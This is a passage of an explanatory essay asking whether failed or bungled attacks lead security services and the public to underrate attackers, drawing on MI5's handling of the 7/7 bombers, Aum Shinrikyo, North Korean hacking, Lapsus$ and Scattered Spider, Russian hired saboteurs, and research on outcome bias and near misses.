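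On 23 March MI5 overheard a conversation in which the two men probably took part. Somebody in the car mentioned the success of the Madrid train bombings earlier that month. That evening the talk at Khyam's flat turned to raising money by fraud, such as selling cars bought on credit and defaulting on bank loans. The listeners were most interested in Khyam's remark that he was moving to Pakistan for good, because it suggested he might be about to attack.

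MI5 classed targets as "essential" if they were likely to be involved in an attack or to know about one, and as "desirable" if they associated with such people or raised money for terrorism. It classed Khan and Tanweer as "desirable". The committee wrote that nothing at the time suggested they were more than "small-time fraudsters" who had some minor contact with the plotters.

The committee chose that phrase years later, and although it sounds contemptuous, it describes what MI5 thought the men were doing rather than how well they did it. MI5 knew of no failed attack by Khan or Tanweer and had no opinion of their skill with explosives. It gave them a low score for intent, not capability.

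It may even have been right about their plans at that point. In November 2004, eight months after Crevice, Khan filmed a farewell to his baby daughter before leaving for Pakistan, where he expected to die. The committee took this to mean that he still had no plan for a suicide attack in Britain.

Involvement in fraud was still little reason to relax about a man who had spent the day with a known bomb plotter. In 2004 MI5 began studying how people become terrorists, and it found that about 60 per cent of those it looked at had been involved in other crime, typically violence or fraud.

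MI5 was extremely short of staff. In 2004 it could give reasonable coverage to only about 6 per cent of its targets. It had inadequate coverage of 42 per cent and none of another 19 per cent, including 52 "essential" targets. Crevice alone took 34,000 hours of surveillance and 45,000 hours of listening and transcription. The investigation produced more than 4,000 telephone contacts, and MI5 had barely begun to go through them when another group started talking about attacks using limousines packed with gas cylinders. That became the new priority. By the committee's account, a "desirable" target came nowhere near getting a share of the remaining resources.

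MI5 judged that the two men were not planning an attack, and it was too short of staff to give further attention to anyone it judged that way. The committee believed that fifteen months of surveillance would very possibly have uncovered the plot. But it also concluded that the extra money MI5 received later would have made no difference in 2004, because nothing marked the two men out from other targets. Both claims can be true if the increase was modest, since the 52 "essential" targets without coverage would have come first.

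MI5 also faced legal limits. It must show good grounds to get a warrant to tap a telephone or bug a house. It never applied for one on Khan or Tanweer, and the committee learned of no internal discussion of applying.

A better case against MI5 is that it failed to connect the information it held about Khan. In 2001 the police photographed about 40 men, including Khan, at a training camp run by two known extremists. They identified nine of the men, but not Khan. In 2004 a detainee described "Ibrahim", from the Leeds area, who had trained in Pakistan the year before. This was also Khan, but when interrogators showed the detainee photographs from Crevice that August, he did not pick Khan out. In January 2005 the police heard that a "Saddique" from Batley, near Leeds, had trained in Afghanistan, but they could not confirm the report.

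The head of MI5 told the committee that identifying "Ibrahim" as Khan might have raised his priority, though not necessarily enough to get him watched. *Could 7/7 have been prevented?*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (a London defence think tank), reports that Khan's name had come up at least six times and notes the committee's criticism of MI5's record keeping.

The committee judged the choices made in 2004 and 2005 "understandable and reasonable". It depended on MI5 for much of its evidence, and some of the old computer records were no longer accessible. But it also read original transcripts and surveillance logs, and its explanation fits the way MI5 treated Khyam. His group stored a huge bag of fertiliser where it could make depot staff curious, and talked freely in a bugged car. MI5 did not take this carelessness as a sign that the group was harmless, and devoted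 nearly all its resources to them.

### Aum Shinrikyo, whose failures nobody saw

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious cult, failed more often than any of these plotters, but it mostly wasn't written off because hardly anybody knew it was attempting attacks. The Strategist's *Aum Shinrikyo's legacy of toxic terror* reports that in 1990 its members sprayed what they believed was botulinum toxin, a deadly nerve poison, from trucks near the Japanese parliament, the Imperial Palace and American bases. The product was harmless and the attacks went unnoticed. In 1993 the cult released anthrax over a neighbourhood. Some birds and pets died, and residents complained about the smell and a strange residue, but nobody fell ill.

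The cult then had more success with chemical weapons. It released sarin, a nerve agent, in the city of Matsumoto in 1994 and on the Tokyo subway in March 1995. The two attacks killed 20 people, according to the American think tank CNAS (2011).

The cult's amateurishness became public only afterwards. Danzig, Sageman and Leighton interviewed senior members in prison for *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), a study of the cult's weapons programmes. One story was about a man who fell into a tank of the bacteria that make botulinum toxin and nearly drowned, but came out unharmed. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, said at the launch that terrorist groups can seem "almost laughable" when they fail, Fox News reported in *Study terror cults persistence key to WMD attack*.

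Being ignored may have helped the cult as much as being underestimated would have. Bleek concludes in *CNS Issue Brief Aum Shinrikyos Biological Weapons Efforts* that its failures did not deter it and that the lack of consequences emboldened it. The Japanese police could not have dismissed attacks they did not know had happened. At most, someone could have investigated the smell more thoroughly.

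### Comic figure, petty criminal, hanger-on

None of these cases meets all three parts of the test, though Hitler's comes closest. The authorities knew about his failed attempt, and he later took power. Some American journalists wrote that the failure showed his lack of skill, but they had no say in whether he went free. The Bavarian officials who did have a say were variously sympathetic, embarrassed, alarmed or reassured by an election.

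The New York group later succeeded, and the FBI had known about some of its members, but there is no proof that anybody rated the threat low because the members were inept. In London, the low rating was recorded and later explained, but the explanation had nothing to do with incompetence. The defenders could not have dismissed Aum because of its failed attempts, since they did not know about them.

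In each of these cases, though, people labelled somebody and didn't reconsider the label. Once American newspapers had described Hitler as a failed revolutionary, it was easy to overlook that he might gain power some other way. MI5's view of Khan as a "small-time fraudster" explained how he might raise money but not what he wanted it for. In New York the damaging label was on the informant, Salem. Supervisors who considered him a fabricator had little reason to ask whether this particular story was true.

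"Hanger-on" is perhaps the easiest label to defend, since most people on the edge of a plot are unimportant, and MI5 eventually ruled out the great majority of Khyam's contacts. But the label describes someone's place in another person's plot, which can change when that plot collapses. The arrests of March 2004 removed Khyam and his closest associates but left Khan and Tanweer, who had only been on the edge of the plot, free to start their own.

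## Has the same happened with hackers and hired saboteurs?

North Korea's hackers are a closer example of this mistake than any of the plotters so far. In 2009 American intelligence agencies judged that they would not be a serious threat for years, and in 2025 North Korean hackers stole about $1.5 billion in a single theft. Teenage hacking gangs and the petty criminals whom Russia hires for sabotage have also looked like amateurs, but officials dealing with them rarely concluded that they were harmless.

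When an attack succeeds after an earlier clumsy attempt, the same attacker may have persisted and improved, a different attacker may have copied the method, or the method may never have needed much skill. The difference matters because arresting a persistent attacker may end the threat from him, but others can still use an easy method until its targets fix the weakness.

### North Korea

When North Korea's ruler Kim Jong-il died in 2011, the country had an estimated 1,024 internet addresses, fewer than most New York City blocks. In *The world once laughed at North Korean cyberpower*, a New York Times article of October 2017, Sanger, Kirkpatrick and Perlroth describe the early years of its hacking unit as a time of mishaps and bluster. Ben Buchanan, a cybersecurity researcher at Harvard, told them that around 2009 the hackers "were a joke". They would carry out a very basic attack on a minor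 government web page, and their sympathisers would then claim they had hacked the US government.

American intelligence agencies similarly dismissed North Korea's hacking ability in a 2009 National Intelligence Estimate, a formal joint assessment. They predicted that the country would need years to become a meaningful threat.

North Korea was already training people, picking out promising students early and sending many of them to China's top computer science programmes. In the late 1990s the FBI noticed North Koreans from the United Nations mission quietly taking university programming courses in New York. It asked James Lewis, then in charge of cybersecurity at the Commerce Department, what to do, and he advised agents to follow them and see what they were doing. The country's tiny internet was a poor measure of its hacking capability, because by 2012 its hackers were working from abroad,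 mainly over Chinese networks.

In March 2013 they wiped data at three major South Korean banks and the country's two largest broadcasters. In August 2014 they broke into the British broadcaster Channel Four, which was planning a drama about a nuclear scientist kidnapped in Pyongyang, but the intrusion ended before it did any damage. The next month they got into Sony Pictures, which was about to release a comedy about assassinating Kim Jong-un, the new ruler. They stayed in its network unnoticed until November, when they destroyed 70 per cent of the studio's computers.

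Sony had asked the State Department about North Korea's threats beforehand. According to Michael Lynton, then the studio's chief executive, officials dismissed them as more "bluster" and nobody mentioned hacking. The failed attack on Channel Four might have been a useful warning, but it became public only when Sanger and colleagues reported it three years later.

The hackers then turned to robbing banks. In February 2016 they got into the computers of Bangladesh's central bank and sent 35 payment orders, worth $951 million, to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, where Bangladesh's bank had an account. Officials later said that the Fed had at first rejected all 35 because details were missing, and that the thieves sent them again the same day. Five went through, for $101 million. One, for $20 million, was meant for a Sri Lankan foundation, but the thieves had typed "fandation", so a bank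 handling the transfer queried it and Bangladesh got that money back. The thieves kept $81 million, about 8.5 per cent of what they had tried to take.

Sanger and colleagues credit the spelling mistake with stopping the rest. It helped, but the Fed was also holding back other orders for checks, partly because a Manila bank's address contained the word "Jupiter", which matched the name of a shipping company under American sanctions. The spelling mistake was easy to fix, and the thieves had already done the hard part of a billion-dollar robbery by getting into a central bank and learning to issue its orders.

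Their next big attack went wrong too. In May 2017 they released WannaCry, a program that locked hundreds of thousands of computers and demanded payment. It crippled parts of Britain's National Health Service but brought in little money. Marcus Hutchins, a self-taught 22-year-old, stopped it by paying $10.69 to register a web address he had found in its code. Investigators thought WannaCry might have been an unfinished weapon that misfired.

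On 21 February 2025 North Korean hackers took about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from Bybit, an exchange based in Dubai. They had tampered with software that Bybit used to approve transfers, so its staff approved the theft believing it was a routine payment. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea within a week. This time the thieves took almost everything they tried to take, more than eighteen times their haul from Bangladesh. Their target was also easier, because cryptocurrency payments do not pass through banks where somebody might query a misspelt name, and nobody can recall them.

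One state's programme kept attacking for sixteen years and became much better at it, even if individual hackers came and went.

It is less certain that being dismissed helped North Korea. Reiss (2017), in *The New York Times Misleads on North Korean Cyber Operations*, accepts that the agencies failed to foresee the threat in 2009, but argues that they tracked it intensely once it emerged. She says the American government had been warning of it for at least five years when the Times article appeared, and South Korea since 2010. She adds that North Korea began seriously building up its hacking only after 2009. If so, the agencies may have been right about the hackers as they were then. Even their forecast was not obviously wrong, since the attack on the South Korean banks came four years later and the one on Sony five.

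The 2009 estimate still meets more of the three-part test than anything in the earlier cases. The agencies wrote that the threat was low because the attacker lacked ability, and the same programme later succeeded. But it is not clear that they based this on bungled attacks. They may have been thinking of the country's poverty and lack of computers. Robert Hannigan, a former head of GCHQ, Britain's electronic intelligence agency, described contempt for the country more than for a failed attempt. He said that people did not take the hackers seriously because the North Koreans were such a mixture of the "weird and absurd and medieval" and the highly sophisticated.

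### Lapsus$ and Scattered Spider

Lapsus$ was a loose gang of hackers based mainly in Britain and Brazil. It had eight to ten known members, several of them juveniles. In 2021 and 2022 it attacked dozens of well-known companies and government agencies. It did much of this in public on the messaging service Telegram, where it boasted, tried to recruit companies' employees and let its followers vote on whom to attack next. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of American officials and security experts, studied it and similar gangs in *Review of the Attacks Associated with Lapsus$ and Related Threat Groups* (2023).

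The gangs mostly got in by deceiving people. They posed as colleagues and talked a company's staff into giving them access. They also bought stolen passwords on criminal markets, and took over employees' phone numbers so that they received the login codes sent by text message. Sometimes they bribed workers in phone shops to help, for as little as $500. Many companies had contracted out their customer service, and the hackers often entered through the contractor. Once inside, they looked for passwords that staff had stored carelessly, in one case in a spreadsheet.

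With methods like these, hackers stole 190 gigabytes of source code from one technology company and 37 gigabytes from another. They also deleted the Brazilian health ministry's database of COVID-19 vaccinations. But they wasted opportunities. Lapsus$ demanded money but rarely followed up. Some attackers took whatever data was easiest to reach and missed more valuable data, and at least once they announced a break-in while still copying files, which let the company cut them off.

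The security company Tenable called its July 2022 study of the Lapsus$ gang "Brazen, Unsophisticated and Illogical". By then the gang had broken into some of the world's best-defended companies, so Tenable can hardly have meant that it was harmless.

The Board's findings on Lapsus$ concerned weak login checks, neglected contractors and a shortage of police resources. It also thought that lighter penalties for juveniles might encourage them to offend again. It did not conclude that anyone had underrated the group because of its blunders. It reported one security researcher's belief that threats from juveniles are "commonly underprioritized", but that complaint was about the attackers' age rather than incompetence.

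City of London Police arrested seven people on 24 March 2022. Five days later Lapsus$ announced that it was "back from vacation" and posted a screenshot of newly stolen data. As Lanterman (2023) recounts, a court found that an 18-year-old from Oxford had belonged to the gang and had leaked clips of an unreleased video game in breach of his bail. In December 2023 a judge sent him to a secure hospital indefinitely after hearing that he still intended to return to hacking as soon as he could, which the court treated as a reason to keep him off the internet. He persisted in hacking, but he was already good at it.

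The FBI last saw Lapsus$ active in September 2022 and thought the arrests had probably caused the decline. Other hackers kept using its method. Scattered Spider, another loose network of mostly young hackers, specialised in ringing a company's IT help desk and posing as an employee who could not log in. In September 2023, about a month after the Cyber Safety Review Board published its report, the network attacked two American casino companies, MGM Resorts and Caesars. MGM put the cost at about $100 million. In its *CSRB 2023 Year in Review* (2024), the Board wrote that attacks that September had reinforced its findings.

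In April 2025 hackers tricked their way into the systems of the British retailer Marks & Spencer. The company stopped taking online orders for about six weeks and expected to lose around £300 million in profit. Within days, hackers also attacked the supermarket chain Co-op and the department store Harrods. Suspicion soon fell on the hacking group Scattered Spider. In July the National Crime Agency arrested four people aged 17 to 20 over the three attacks. In September prosecutors charged two teenagers over a 2024 attack on London's transport authority.

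Some of the same people may have kept attacking. The Board found that these gangs shared members and could not rule out that people from Lapsus$ had joined other gangs. But the attackers of 2025 did not need to be any better than Lapsus$, because companies were still giving access to callers who sounded convincing.

The method took skill. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the hackers had a "remarkable understanding" of how their targets did business. Little of their skill was technical, so an analyst who judged these gangs only by the software they wrote would have rated their capability close to zero. But they could buy what they lacked. The Board reckoned that a low-skill attack using stolen logins cost a few thousand dollars to start and could work even against a well-defended organisation.

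The attacks sometimes failed, mostly against companies with several layers of defence. A failed attack was better evidence about the company's defences than about the gang's ability, and the gang could try another company.

### Russia's hired saboteurs

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, European governments expelled hundreds of Russian officials, most of whom they believed to be spies. Western governments say Russia has since hired amateurs to carry out sabotage, many of them recruited over Telegram and paid by the job, but Russia denies this.

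Some of these jobs, such as arson, need hardly any skill. In March 2024 a small-time drug dealer working for the Russian mercenary group Wagner arranged for several men to burn down a warehouse in east London that held supplies for Ukraine. The police caught them, but the fire had already done about £1 million of damage.

Other operations combine expert planning with amateur labour. In July 2024, parcels posted in Lithuania with incendiary devices inside caught fire at courier depots in Leipzig, near Warsaw and in Birmingham. Nobody was hurt, but Thomas Haldenwang, then the head of Germany's domestic intelligence service, told parliament that the Leipzig parcel would have brought down an aircraft if it had ignited in flight, and that only luck had prevented this. Western officials suspected that Russian military intelligence was testing a way to attack cargo flights to North America, in which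 case the fires were more a successful test than a failed attack.

On 15 November 2025 a bomb exploded under a freight train on the railway from Warsaw to Lublin, a supply route to Ukraine. It damaged the track but did not derail the train, and the driver did not notice. Two days later, farther along the line, a train carrying hundreds of passengers had to brake suddenly because of damage to the overhead cables. Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, blamed two Ukrainians working for Russian intelligence, who had already escaped to Belarus. A Ukrainian court had convicted one of them of sabotage that May. Although the bomb had not derailed the train, Tusk said this was perhaps the most serious security situation in Poland since the invasion of Ukraine.

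Leipzig became a target again in 2026. On 4 August the authorities found and defused a drone loaded with explosives near a Ukrainian plane at the airport. It was reportedly one of three drones, and one had hit a Ukrainian Antonov aircraft without exploding, according to *Germany blames Moscow for Leipzig drone attack, closes consulate and cultural center* (Thomas, 2026). Investigators had identified two suspects by early September, according to *Germany will close Russia’s Bonn consulate* (Stanovych, 2026).

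The German interior minister, Alexander Dobrindt, told reporters that the device showed great technical expertise and painstaking planning, but that Russia seemed to have left the execution to "low-level" agents, according to *Germany blames Russia for last month's attempted drone attack at Leipzig airport* (Moulson, 2026). A Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman called the accusation a contrived pretext. Although the attack had failed, Germany announced that it would close the Russian consulate in Bonn.

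MI5 has made a similar distinction for several years. In October 2024 its head, Ken McCallum, said that using proxies had made Russian operations less professional and easier to disrupt, according to the BBC's *Russia on mission to cause mayhem on UK streets, warns MI5*. He also warned in that speech of arson and sabotage carried out with "increasing recklessness", as quoted in BreakingNews.ie's *Russian spies plotting to cause mayhem on streets of UK and Europe*. Both can be true because a careless arsonist may be easier to catch and also more likely to kill someone by accident.

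MI5's investigations into threats from hostile states, including Russia and Iran, had also risen by 48 per cent in the year before that speech. In October 2025 McCallum reported that the number of people under investigation for possibly working for such states had risen by 35 per cent in a year (Paton Walsh, 2025, *'A new era'*).

He was more scornful in October 2026, when he said that Russian intelligence services were "scrambling to pay criminals to do their bidding" and that a great power with the upper hand would not behave like this, according to Meduza's *Britain’s domestic intelligence agency is devoting more resources to foreign threats* (2026). But he also called Russia "aggressor number one" and said that it was escalating, according to Reuters' *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK* (2026). By then MI5 was devoting more resources to state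 threats than it had during the Cold War, so whatever he thought of the recruits, he was not treating them as harmless.

The recruits seldom get the chance to improve, because many do one job and then go to prison. Whoever hires them keeps trying, as Abaaoud did. If the Western governments are right, Russia sent a firebomb through Leipzig airport in 2024 and explosive drones to the same airport two years later.

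Amateurs may also be getting help that their employers do not provide. McCallum said MI5 had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and attack methods, so a low opinion of an amateur's skill may now become outdated sooner.

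## Why does a failed attack reassure the people it was aimed at?

People judge a danger partly by how it happened to turn out. When a bomb fails to go off, the bomber looks like a fool and the risk seems to have been small all along. Psychologists have found this tendency in judgements about surgery, space missions and hurricanes. Failed terrorist attacks fit the pattern less clearly, because the public is usually alarmed at first and any complacency comes later.

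### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result, even when the result adds no information about how good the decision was. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) asked 20 students to rate medical decisions from 3 (clearly correct) to −3 (inexcusable) based on short descriptions. In one, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition could have a bypass operation that would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8 per cent of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the odds were the same in both versions.

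Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether the result ought to count. Seven said no, but those seven still rated the successful decisions higher. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the heart-surgery test online in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023), with 692 people who each saw only one version. On average, they rated the decision 1.78 when the operation succeeded and 0.68 when it failed. Most participants thought the result should count, so their ratings were consistent with their beliefs. But even the 44 who thought it should not count gave average ratings of 1.71 after a success and 0.96 after a failure.

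A physician might know something about the patient that the students did not, so Baron and Hershey also tried simple gambles. They told 40 people about a man choosing between a certain $200 and an 80 per cent chance of $300, and said he knew nothing they didn't. On a scale from 30 to −30, his decision to gamble scored 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. His decision to take the $200 scored 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have paid out.

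These people were judging decisions, not threats, so the obvious parallel is with the defenders' own decisions. If a bomb fails, the security arrangements that let the bomber through seem to have been good enough. The failure may also make the attacker seem less able than he is. In a further experiment, Baron and Hershey asked people to rate the competence of physicians who advised on operations but did not perform them. In one pair of cases, the physician scored 77.8 out of 100 when the patient lived and 66.2 when the patient died. This is weak evidence, because the scores in the other five pairs differed by less than three points.

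Baron and Hershey suggest several reasons why people judge decisions by their results. Doing so usually works, so people do it even where it makes no sense. A bad result also draws attention to the arguments against the decision, although their tests showed that this could explain only part of the bias. People may also treat luck as a personal quality, so if a bomb fails because its fuse got damp, they may expect the bomber's next fuse to get damp too.

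Results can be evidence, however. Baron and Hershey point out that someone who draws a red card from a deck of unknown composition learns a little about how many red cards it holds. A failed bombing is more like that than like the roulette wheel, because an analyst does not know in advance how likely the bomb was to work. He is right to lower his estimate of the bomber's ability somewhat, and is biased only if he lowers it too far.

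### Near misses

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate the manager of a space mission. The mission succeeded in one version, failed in another, and avoided failure only by luck in a third. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the manager whose mission failed. In further experiments, people who knew about earlier near misses chose riskier options than people who did not. Dillon and Tinsley's explanation is that a near miss makes a situation feel safer even when the calculated probability of harm stays the same.

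Dillon and Tinsley later tested this with hurricanes. In *Why Near‐Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes* (2011), they and Cronin argue that people mistake good fortune for resilience. Someone whose house has survived several storms because the wind changed may conclude that the house is strong. *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making* (2015) compared people who had read about an earlier, harmless near miss with people who had read about one with obvious bad effects and people who had read about none. The first group were the least likely to protect themselves. They were no more willing to take risks than the others, but they felt more optimistic.

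People can see the same near miss as a disaster they avoided or as one that almost happened. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin explored this in *How near-miss events amplify or attenuate risky decision making* (2012), with scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises in the hurricane season and deep-water oil drilling. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes their distinction, in which the first interpretation is called "resilient" and the second "vulnerable". People who see an event as resilient take fewer precautions next time, while people who see it as vulnerable take more precautions than the first group.

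Suppose a bomb fails to explode in a railway station because its detonator is damp. The manager can truthfully tell staff that patrols arrived quickly and the evacuation went smoothly, or that the bomb would have killed forty people if the detonator had been dry. Staff who hear only about the response are more likely to relax.

The frightening reading of a near miss makes people more careful only in comparison with the reassuring one. According to an article on interpreting near misses from AIHA, an American association for workplace health and safety, people who hear about a vulnerable near miss take about as many precautions as people who hear about no near miss at all. The frightening reading cancels the reassurance but adds little or no caution, so anyone who hopes that a narrow escape will make staff more careful than before may be disappointed.

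Dillon thinks near misses change people's sense of the danger or the consequences, not their estimate of how likely the event is. If so, giving people the correct probability won't help much, because they may already accept it.

A failed attack shows that somebody wants to do harm, so people might reasonably find it more alarming than a hurricane that turns away at the last moment. A hurricane has no aims, and one that misses doesn't show whether the next will come ashore.

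### Failed terrorist attacks

*Evolving Risk Perceptions About Near-Miss Terrorist Events* (Dillon, Tinsley and Burns, 2014) reports one field study and two laboratory experiments on failed attacks. Public concern rises and then subsides after a failed attack, as it does after a successful one. As time passed, participants thought the attempt had come less close to succeeding and saw less risk of similar attacks. The fall in perceived closeness partly explained the fall in perceived risk.

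How close a bomb came to exploding depends on what happened that day. Investigators may learn more about it afterwards, but the passing of time alone doesn't change how close it came. People have better reason to lower their estimate of the risk of another attack, since a few quiet months are some evidence that nobody is about to try again.

Concern about terrorism in general faded more slowly than concern about one type of attack, and new attempts revived it. Participants with nothing to compare an attack with found it hard to judge how close it had come or how much risk remained, and people who knew about different earlier attempts could judge the same event differently. An officer who knew of only one of the botched Islamic State plots of 2014 and 2015 therefore had little to compare it with.

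Participants in related work at CREATE, a terrorism research centre at the University of Southern California, largely discounted a near-miss attack and luck's part in preventing casualties, according to *Individuals’ Responses to Near-Miss Events over Time*.

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Britain. In *Are the effects of terrorism short-lived?*, Bove, Efthyvoulou and Pickard used a monthly internet survey of about 1,300 people that ran from 2004 to 2014. Respondents said whether the risk of terrorism to British citizens was getting better or worse. They could not have known when an attack would come, so the researchers could compare those who answered in the 30 days before it with those who answered afterwards.

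They began with three deadly attacks: the London bombings of July 2005, the attack on Glasgow airport in June 2007 and the murder of the soldier Lee Rigby in May 2013. About 52 per cent of people said the risk was getting worse before these attacks, and more than 75 per cent said so in the first few days afterwards. The figure was still well above its old level up to four months later.

Bove and colleagues then looked at three foiled attacks on aircraft, in August 2006, December 2009 and October 2010. Concern rose after these too, but in the first week the increase was about 40 per cent smaller than after the deadly attacks. Over the rest of the month it was about a quarter as large, and after that it disappeared. People were slightly angrier and more disgusted for a few weeks, but no more afraid or uneasy.

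| Time since the attack | Deadly attacks | Foiled attacks |
|---|---|---|
| First week | Large rise in concern | Rise about 40% smaller |
| Rest of the first month | Rise continues | Rise about a quarter as large |
| Second to fourth months | Smaller, but still clear | Back to the old level |

Only some of the foiled attacks were bungled. In August 2006 British police arrested the plotters before they reached an airport, while on 25 December 2009 a passenger on a flight to Detroit tried to detonate a bomb in his underwear, but it burned without exploding. An average across such different events can't show how people react to incompetence in particular.

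The deadly attacks were not all competent either. At Glasgow, two men drove a burning jeep into the terminal, and the only person who died was one of them. Concern still rose about as much in the first week as it had after the London bombings, but it was roughly back to its old level after the first month, as it was after Rigby's murder. Of the three attacks, only the London bombings still had a strong effect after four months. How long people stay worried seems to depend on the number of victims and the amount of news coverage, as well as on whether the attack succeeded.

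In the hurricane experiments, people who knew about a harmless near miss took fewer precautions than people who didn't. But neither Bove and colleagues nor Dillon, Tinsley and Burns found that a failed attack left people less worried than they had been before it. Instead, the public seems to become alarmed and then forget. That can still be a mistake, because an attempt that reveals a previously unknown enemy should leave people more worried than they were before it.

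### When people overreact

A failed attack can also frighten people far more than it should. In *The Path Well Taken* (Cato Unbound, 2009), William Burns, who later co-wrote the 2014 study, describes "probability neglect", in which people fix on how terrible an attack would be and ignore how unlikely it is. He and the psychologist Paul Slovic had simulated how fear spreads through a community after different disasters. They predicted that fear would be much stronger after a terrorist attack than after an accident or a natural disaster, and that it would rise quickly and fall slowly.

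The British results fit that prediction for the London bombings but not for the foiled attacks, after which fear barely rose. A study of American polls by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found that the underwear bomb of December 2009 affected public opinion about terrorism only temporarily.

A few weeks of fear can produce rules that last for years. The Cato Institute argues that public fear was the main cause of the extraordinary counterterrorism measures adopted after September 2001, and that politicians and officials were mostly responding to it. In December 2001 Richard Reid failed to light a bomb in his shoe on a flight to Miami. American airports later made most passengers take off their shoes, and kept the rule until 2025. Nobody knows how many shoe bombs this prevented, so it is unclear whether the rule was excessive.

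Officials can reduce the fear with messages meant to make people think about the risk analytically. In the CREATE research, people who read such a message along with the news of an attack were less likely to put off going to a public event than people who read only the news. But such messages could reassure people so much that they stop worrying altogether.

### Are professionals any better?

Most participants in these studies were students or members of the public. An intelligence analyst has seen many failed plots, has colleagues who will question her conclusions, and may spend months on one case, so we can't safely assume that she reacts like a student reading a paragraph about a hurricane.

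Professional experience doesn't remove the tendency. The NASA staff in the 2008 study rated the lucky manager much as the students did. Experts in risk analysis and natural disasters also showed the near-miss effect in the 2011 hurricane research, according to the press-release service Newswise. Aiyer and colleagues cite research on basketball coaches, who were more likely to change their strategy after a loss than after a win, even when the loss was so narrow that they could learn almost nothing from it. But they also cite Liaw and colleagues (2019), who found less outcome bias among more senior medical staff, so experience may help.

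The organisation also affects whether people recognise a near miss. Peter Madsen and his colleagues studied NASA's records of problems on unmanned missions from 1989 to 2010. The engineering magazine Design World reports that NASA was more likely to recognise a near miss when its leaders stressed safety over goals such as efficiency, and when the mission seemed important. Tinsley wrote in 2023 that some organisations fail to learn from near misses because of bad leadership, and others because of basic psychology.

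None of this research tested whether intelligence analysts underrate an attacker who has failed, though Dillon, Tinsley and Burns warn agencies about biases that may arise when analysts look at a series of failed attacks. The historical cases only modestly support this worry. French intelligence became more alarmed about Abdelhamid Abaaoud as his plots failed, perhaps because it was looking for the man behind them and could compare each plot with the last.

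### Reasons that have little to do with psychology

A security service can also neglect a bungler without anyone feeling reassured, most simply because it is short of staff, as MI5 was in 2004. An officer who has to leave most files alone will find it easier to justify closing the file on a man who wired his bomb wrongly than on one who wired it correctly. Over time the service may come to believe that the men it lacked the staff to watch did not need watching. This is plausible, but none of the services discussed so far left a record of it happening.

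Labels such as "criminal" and "mentally ill" cause a different problem. A label often determines which unit handles a case, what powers it has and what counts as success. A detective investigating fraud wants a conviction for fraud, and may have no reason to ask what the money was for. If doctors find that an attacker is mentally ill, officials may treat the attack as a medical matter and stop looking for accomplices. Even if the diagnosis is correct, the attacker can still kill people, and someone else can still direct him. Labels can also send three failed attempts to three different units, so that no one sees them together.

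Officials also have good reason to belittle attackers in public. Terrorists want people to fear them, and a government that calls them dangerous professionals helps them recruit. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, has mocked Russia's reliance on hired criminals while treating Russia as a serious threat. Public mockery is therefore poor evidence of what a security service believes, but most of the ministers, police officers and companies who hear it have not seen the service's secret assessment.

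A service that has just stopped a plot wants credit for it, so it has an incentive to present the failure as proof that its defences worked. In Dillon's terms, it is describing a resilient near miss, the kind that makes people less careful. The service may persuade its own staff of this as well as everyone else.

Fear of blame works the other way, making analysts less likely to dismiss a failed attacker. An analyst who dismisses a future murderer may have to explain himself to a parliamentary inquiry, whereas a false alarm about a harmless bungler wastes some colleagues' time. Baron and Hershey remark that governments do not usually set up commissions of inquiry into decisions that turned out well. Inquiries are themselves open to outcome bias, because their members know what happened. The Intelligence and Security Committee largely resisted this bias when it judged MI5's decisions about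 two of the London bombers reasonable.

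## How much does a failure tell you about the next attempt?

After a failed attack, how much less dangerous the attacker should seem depends on how many more times he will try, whether he is improving, and whether anyone already knew he meant harm. The four calculations below illustrate the reasoning with invented numbers and don't estimate any real threat.

### A small chance, repeated

Suppose an attacker has a 10 per cent chance of success each time he tries, and nothing changes between attempts. His first attempt has a 90 per cent chance of failing, but the chance that ten attempts all fail is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. That leaves about a 65 per cent chance that at least one of the ten succeeds.

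An officer who predicts that each attempt will fail will usually be right, but will probably still see one succeed. Even after two failures, there is still a 57 per cent chance that at least one of the remaining eight attempts will succeed.

### Three failures in a row

An analyst rarely knows an attacker's success rate. Suppose she starts by treating every rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely, so her expected rate is 50 per cent. By a standard result, her expected rate after n failures and no successes is 1/(n + 2). Three failures cut it to 1/5, or 20 per cent.

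Suppose the attacker will try five more times. The chance that the next attempt fails is 4/5. Each failure lowers the estimated chance of success, so if the attempts keep failing, the chance of failure rises to 5/6, then 6/7, 7/8 and 8/9. Multiplying the five fractions gives a 4/9 chance that all five attempts fail, so the chance of at least one success is 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

Before any failures, the same calculation would have given her 5/6, or 83 per cent, for five attempts. So the three failures should reassure her, but a successful attack in the next five attempts is still more likely than not. After twenty failures, the figure would be 19 per cent. These figures depend on her starting assumption, which favours the attacker. They would all be lower if she had good reason to think that most bombers fail.

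### A failure that reveals intent

Suppose the police have 40,000 suspects, of whom 5 per cent, or 2,000, seriously intend an attack. Half of the serious suspects make an attempt, and half of those attempts fail, which gives 500 failures. The other 38,000 are mostly talkers. Only 0.5 per cent of them attempt anything, and all of those attempts fail, which adds 190 failures.

Of these 690 people who failed, 500 are serious, so a failed attempt raises the chance that a suspect is serious from 5 per cent to 72 per cent.

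His failure is also evidence of lower skill. If success rates among serious suspects are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, one failure cuts his expected rate from 1/2 to 1/3. Before the attempt, the chance that he was serious and would succeed if he tried was 5 per cent × 1/2, or 2.5 per cent. Now it is 72 per cent × 1/3, or about 24 per cent, which is nearly ten times as high even though he seems less skilful.

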